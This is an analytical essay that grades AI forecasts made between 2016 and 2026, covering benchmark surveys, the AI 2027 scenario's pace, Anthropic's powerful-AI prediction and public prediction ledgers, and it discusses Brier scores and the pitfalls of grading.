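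Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The forecasters' success on benchmarks therefore did not extend to every topic, although three questions are too few to conclude that they are bad at predicting risk ratings. The survey also asked about persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so nobody could score those forecasts.

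The AI Digest chose questions to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research, and the AI Futures Project helped with Epoch's review. Most participants were followers of the AI Digest, and half expected HLMI by 2030. This doesn't make the grades unfair, since the answers are public numbers. But a sceptic might have asked how many firms had replaced staff with AI, and forecasts on that question could have scored quite differently.

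### Who underestimated progress in 2026

Forecasters on the LEAP panel answered similar questions in 2025, some with deadlines at the end of 2026. One of them, Benjamin Todd, argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. In October, he graded himself and others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
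|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Well below Todd's | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
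| Annualised AI revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Three of the five results fell within the ranges he had predicted, or looked likely to, and his other two predictions were much too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

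LEAP wrote the questions, but Todd chose which ones to discuss, and he graded some of them before their deadlines. Early grading favours his conclusion. A forecast of 3 hours for December is too low once AI reaches 3 hours in April, but nobody can show that $225 billion is too high until the year ends. If half of a group's forecasts for December are too low and half are too high, a grader who counts only the clear errors in October will find only underestimates.

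That bias can't explain the biggest misses, such as a programming score that was already more than twice Todd's forecast a year before the deadline. Epoch's review, which scored forecasts after their deadlines, also found more underestimates than overestimates. But forecasters don't always err in this direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, with what had happened six years later, and judged the surveyed researchers' overall view of progress "just right".

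Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each period, but early on they come closer to doubling. An AI that goes from 2% to 4% in one period is more likely to go from 10% to 20% in a later one than from 10% to 12%.

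In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, much earlier than most forecasters expected, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. If the proof holds, his Brier score is 0.86. The researchers' forecast can't be scored in the same way, because the probability they gave to 2026 can't be inferred from a median.

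### How fast reality is following AI 2027

A scenario has no single deadline, but readers can check each of its details as the dates pass. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 50% means that reality is moving half as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. At that pace, the scenario's progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

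The grade depends heavily on how the group combines its measures. Averaging within each category first gave 58–66%, while a plain average of all 15 predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the plain average gives that topic nearly half the weight. This was a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but the group chose it after seeing the results.

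A single measure can be just as hard to grade. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the public forecast. The 104% figure is useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

The strongest dispute was about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Steve Newman argued on Second Thoughts that uplift was the most important part of the scenario, and the group had graded it at just 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. AI Futures Project explained to another reader that the group's estimate for early 2025 was too high because the group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed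 programmers down.

An invented example shows how this can produce a figure as low as 17%. Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and the group now thinks it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift rose by 0.05 of the expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.20, or 67%. Using the original starting point makes an overestimate of the initial uplift look like slow progress. Newman still had a point, because research that starts from a lower uplift will take longer to reach full automation.

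Newman also cited a grade of 80% for revenue. Lifland explained that this was the average of the grades for revenue and company valuation. Valuation had scored 44%, which implies about 116% for revenue alone.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to 70–90%. It had also dropped some older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these was far too high: the scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best real score was 74.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the change in what was graded. Readers could have checked this if AI Futures Project had also published the new grade on the old list of measures.

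Small differences in pace have large effects on the arrival date. The group calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

Some of the story's events can't be scored by pace. The August review found that the story's early 2026 chapter, on automated coding, was very close to reality. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The group also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike the company in the story, could not yet secure their systems against insider threats, if those include AI agents. An average pace leaves out these failures, so readers also need the list of individual outcomes.

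### Grading a loose claim

Company heads rarely give graders this much detail. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as at least equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt turned this into a forecast that could be proved wrong.

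From Amodei's published description, he inferred that such a system could automate virtually all AI research, nearly all the remote work in scientific research at most companies, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as failed if AI was obviously incapable of all this at the start of July 2027.

Anthropic gave no probability for its prediction. Greenblatt thought "we expect" suggested more than 50%, while phrases such as "could" elsewhere suggested perhaps 25%. He settled on 50% as Anthropic's probability. His own was about 6%. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence will favour him by 1.9 to 1 (94 ÷ 50), or by only 1.25 to 1 if Anthropic meant 25%. If it does happen, the evidence will favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 (50 ÷ 6).

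Greenblatt also looked for earlier signs by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline and working backwards to what should already be true at each date if powerful AI was coming in March 2027.

| Date | What should be true if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
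| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

These are his guesses at Anthropic's view, so missing one would not refute the company, but they show how far there was to go. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is far short of finishing most tasks that last months. Those tasks come from another company and include more than engineering, but the gap is very large. The figures for speed look better for Anthropic. Its staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, though METR gave those quick polls very little weight.

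The forecast Greenblatt used as evidence was also too pessimistic. He expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI reached 3 hours in April. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes a METR chart on which AI had already reached 16 hours.

The forecast was still open in late November 2026, and nobody had shown that AI could do all AI research. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but it also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. So one of Amodei's examples may have come true, while another still looked distant.

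Amodei's prediction about programming has already come due. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September at the latest. He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether throwaway scripts counted. The claim was clearly wrong for all the code in the world but closer for Anthropic's, since Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code the company kept and a larger share of its single-use scripts. Greenblatt still concluded that the prediction had not come true. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so even on the most generous reading, Amodei was at least eight months early.

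A grader should report both that Amodei missed the deadline and that the share of code written by AI at his own company came close to 90% within about a year of his claim. That roughly fits Todd's advice about company heads. Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by about March 2026, but the word "may" makes that claim too weak to grade.

Greenblatt thinks the share of code is a poor measure. In 2025, AI was writing perhaps most of Anthropic's code, but staff reported that it made them only 20–40% faster. Amodei could have been right about the 90% and still have told people little about when AI would automate research.

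### Public ledgers of predictions

Several websites and authors keep running lists of predictions and mark them as they come due. Their totals are hard to compare.

| Ledger | Who chose the predictions | Who grades them | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Benaich, who made them | Benaich | 33 of 69 correct |
| Rodney Brooks's scorecard | Brooks, who made them | Brooks | Checked each January against the dates he gave |
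| AI Forecast Ledger | The site, from "the loudest public predictions" | The site, with checks by AI models | 1 hit and 4 misses |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | The post's author | The author, or sometimes the forecaster | Includes "mostly false" |

Benaich's 48% and the AI Forecast Ledger's 20% don't show that he forecasts better than the people it grades. He picks his own questions each year, and anyone can score well by predicting easy things. The site collects bold claims, which fail more often. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five of its 11 claims in September 2026, so a sixth that proved correct would have raised its figure from 20% to 33%.

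The site publishes its criteria and links its evidence, so readers can check each verdict. One verdict looks doubtful. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence that his advice was bad, but his forecast was about what AI could do, and the number of radiologists depends on whether hospitals adopt it. Grading the advice and the forecast separately would be fairer.

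Partial credit causes similar trouble. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger calls this a miss, while *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" because AI's abilities are uneven. Neither grade takes the word "probably" into account. *2025 in AI predictions* also includes a prediction that can be scored without deciding whether to give partial credit. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36.

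A ledger that ignores probabilities also scores a lucky guess the same as a good forecast. The site's only hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet alone doesn't show how likely Yudkowsky thought this was.

All five settled claims predicted that AI would achieve something, so the site's 20% figure is no evidence of how often sceptics are right. The site also lists Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away, but that is still pending. Todd gives an example of a sceptic's wrong prediction that belongs in such a list. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

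Brooks, a roboticist, has done more than most sceptics to make himself accountable. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he plans to review them every January until 2050. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which is easy to check but gives him credit for every earlier year in which it doesn't happen. If he had attached probabilities, readers could see that this credit is sometimes small. For example, if AGI doesn't arrive by a given date, the result favours a sceptic who gave it a 2% chance over someone who gave it 10% by only 1.09 to 1 (98% divided by 90%).

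It also matters who grades a forecast. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI's next five years. "He got it all right," wrote Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander immediately listed exceptions. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, American limits on chip exports to China came more than a year earlier than he forecast, and an expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. A friendly review is still useful to readers if it lists the misses, as this one does. AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous site, warns that its assessments are AI-assisted and that readers should check the sources.

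### Whether benchmark accuracy carries over to AGI dates

Readers want these scores mainly to decide whose AGI date to believe. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on whether AI will pass a given test by next year can still be badly calibrated on when AGI will arrive.

Epoch's review is the closest thing to a direct test. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So a year of benchmark results gave readers no good reason to prefer either group's dates. But the sample included few sceptics, since nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040.

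Ajeya Cotra's record shows that a forecaster can be better at one of the two skills than the other. She placed third of the 421. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her 2020 model correctly assumed that more computing power would keep driving progress, but its median date for AGI, in the 2050s, was about 20 years later than seems plausible today. AGI has not arrived, so this judgment relies on newer forecasts and could turn out to be wrong. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own date to 2040.

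Benchmark results can rule out some reasons for expecting AGI late but not others. Ege Erdil expects AGI much later than Lifland does, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. In this invented example, a reader considers three views before seeing a year of fast benchmark progress.

| View | Belief before | Chance it gave to fast benchmark progress | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
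| AGI soon | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| AGI late, because benchmark progress will slow | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| AGI late, because benchmarks differ from real work | 30% | 80% | 39% |

The reader is now more confident in early AGI, but almost all of that increase came from losing confidence in the view that benchmarks would stall. The relative odds of the other two views have not changed, and another year of high scores won't change them.

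Evidence beyond the benchmarks is mixed. AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, which is hard to explain if AI is useless for real work. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. Hanania accepts in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

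Forecasters may also be overconfident about benchmarks. Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving "0 to 100". If people are this overconfident about a contest a few years away, readers should probably widen their AGI ranges.

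Anyone who has to rely on other people's forecasts needs some evidence about whom to trust, and past predictions provide some. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next, which is sensible advice for someone making plans.

The most useful evidence would come from questions on which short and long timelines imply different answers. For example, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Suppose someone who expects AGI soon gives an 80% chance that the agents will complete at least 60% a year later, and someone who doubts that benchmarks reflect real work gives a 30% chance. Reaching 60% would favour the first person's view by 2.7 to 1, and falling short would favour the sceptic's by 3.5 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than the 1.5 to 1 from a missed AGI date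 in 2027, and would concern the kind of work the two sides disagree about.
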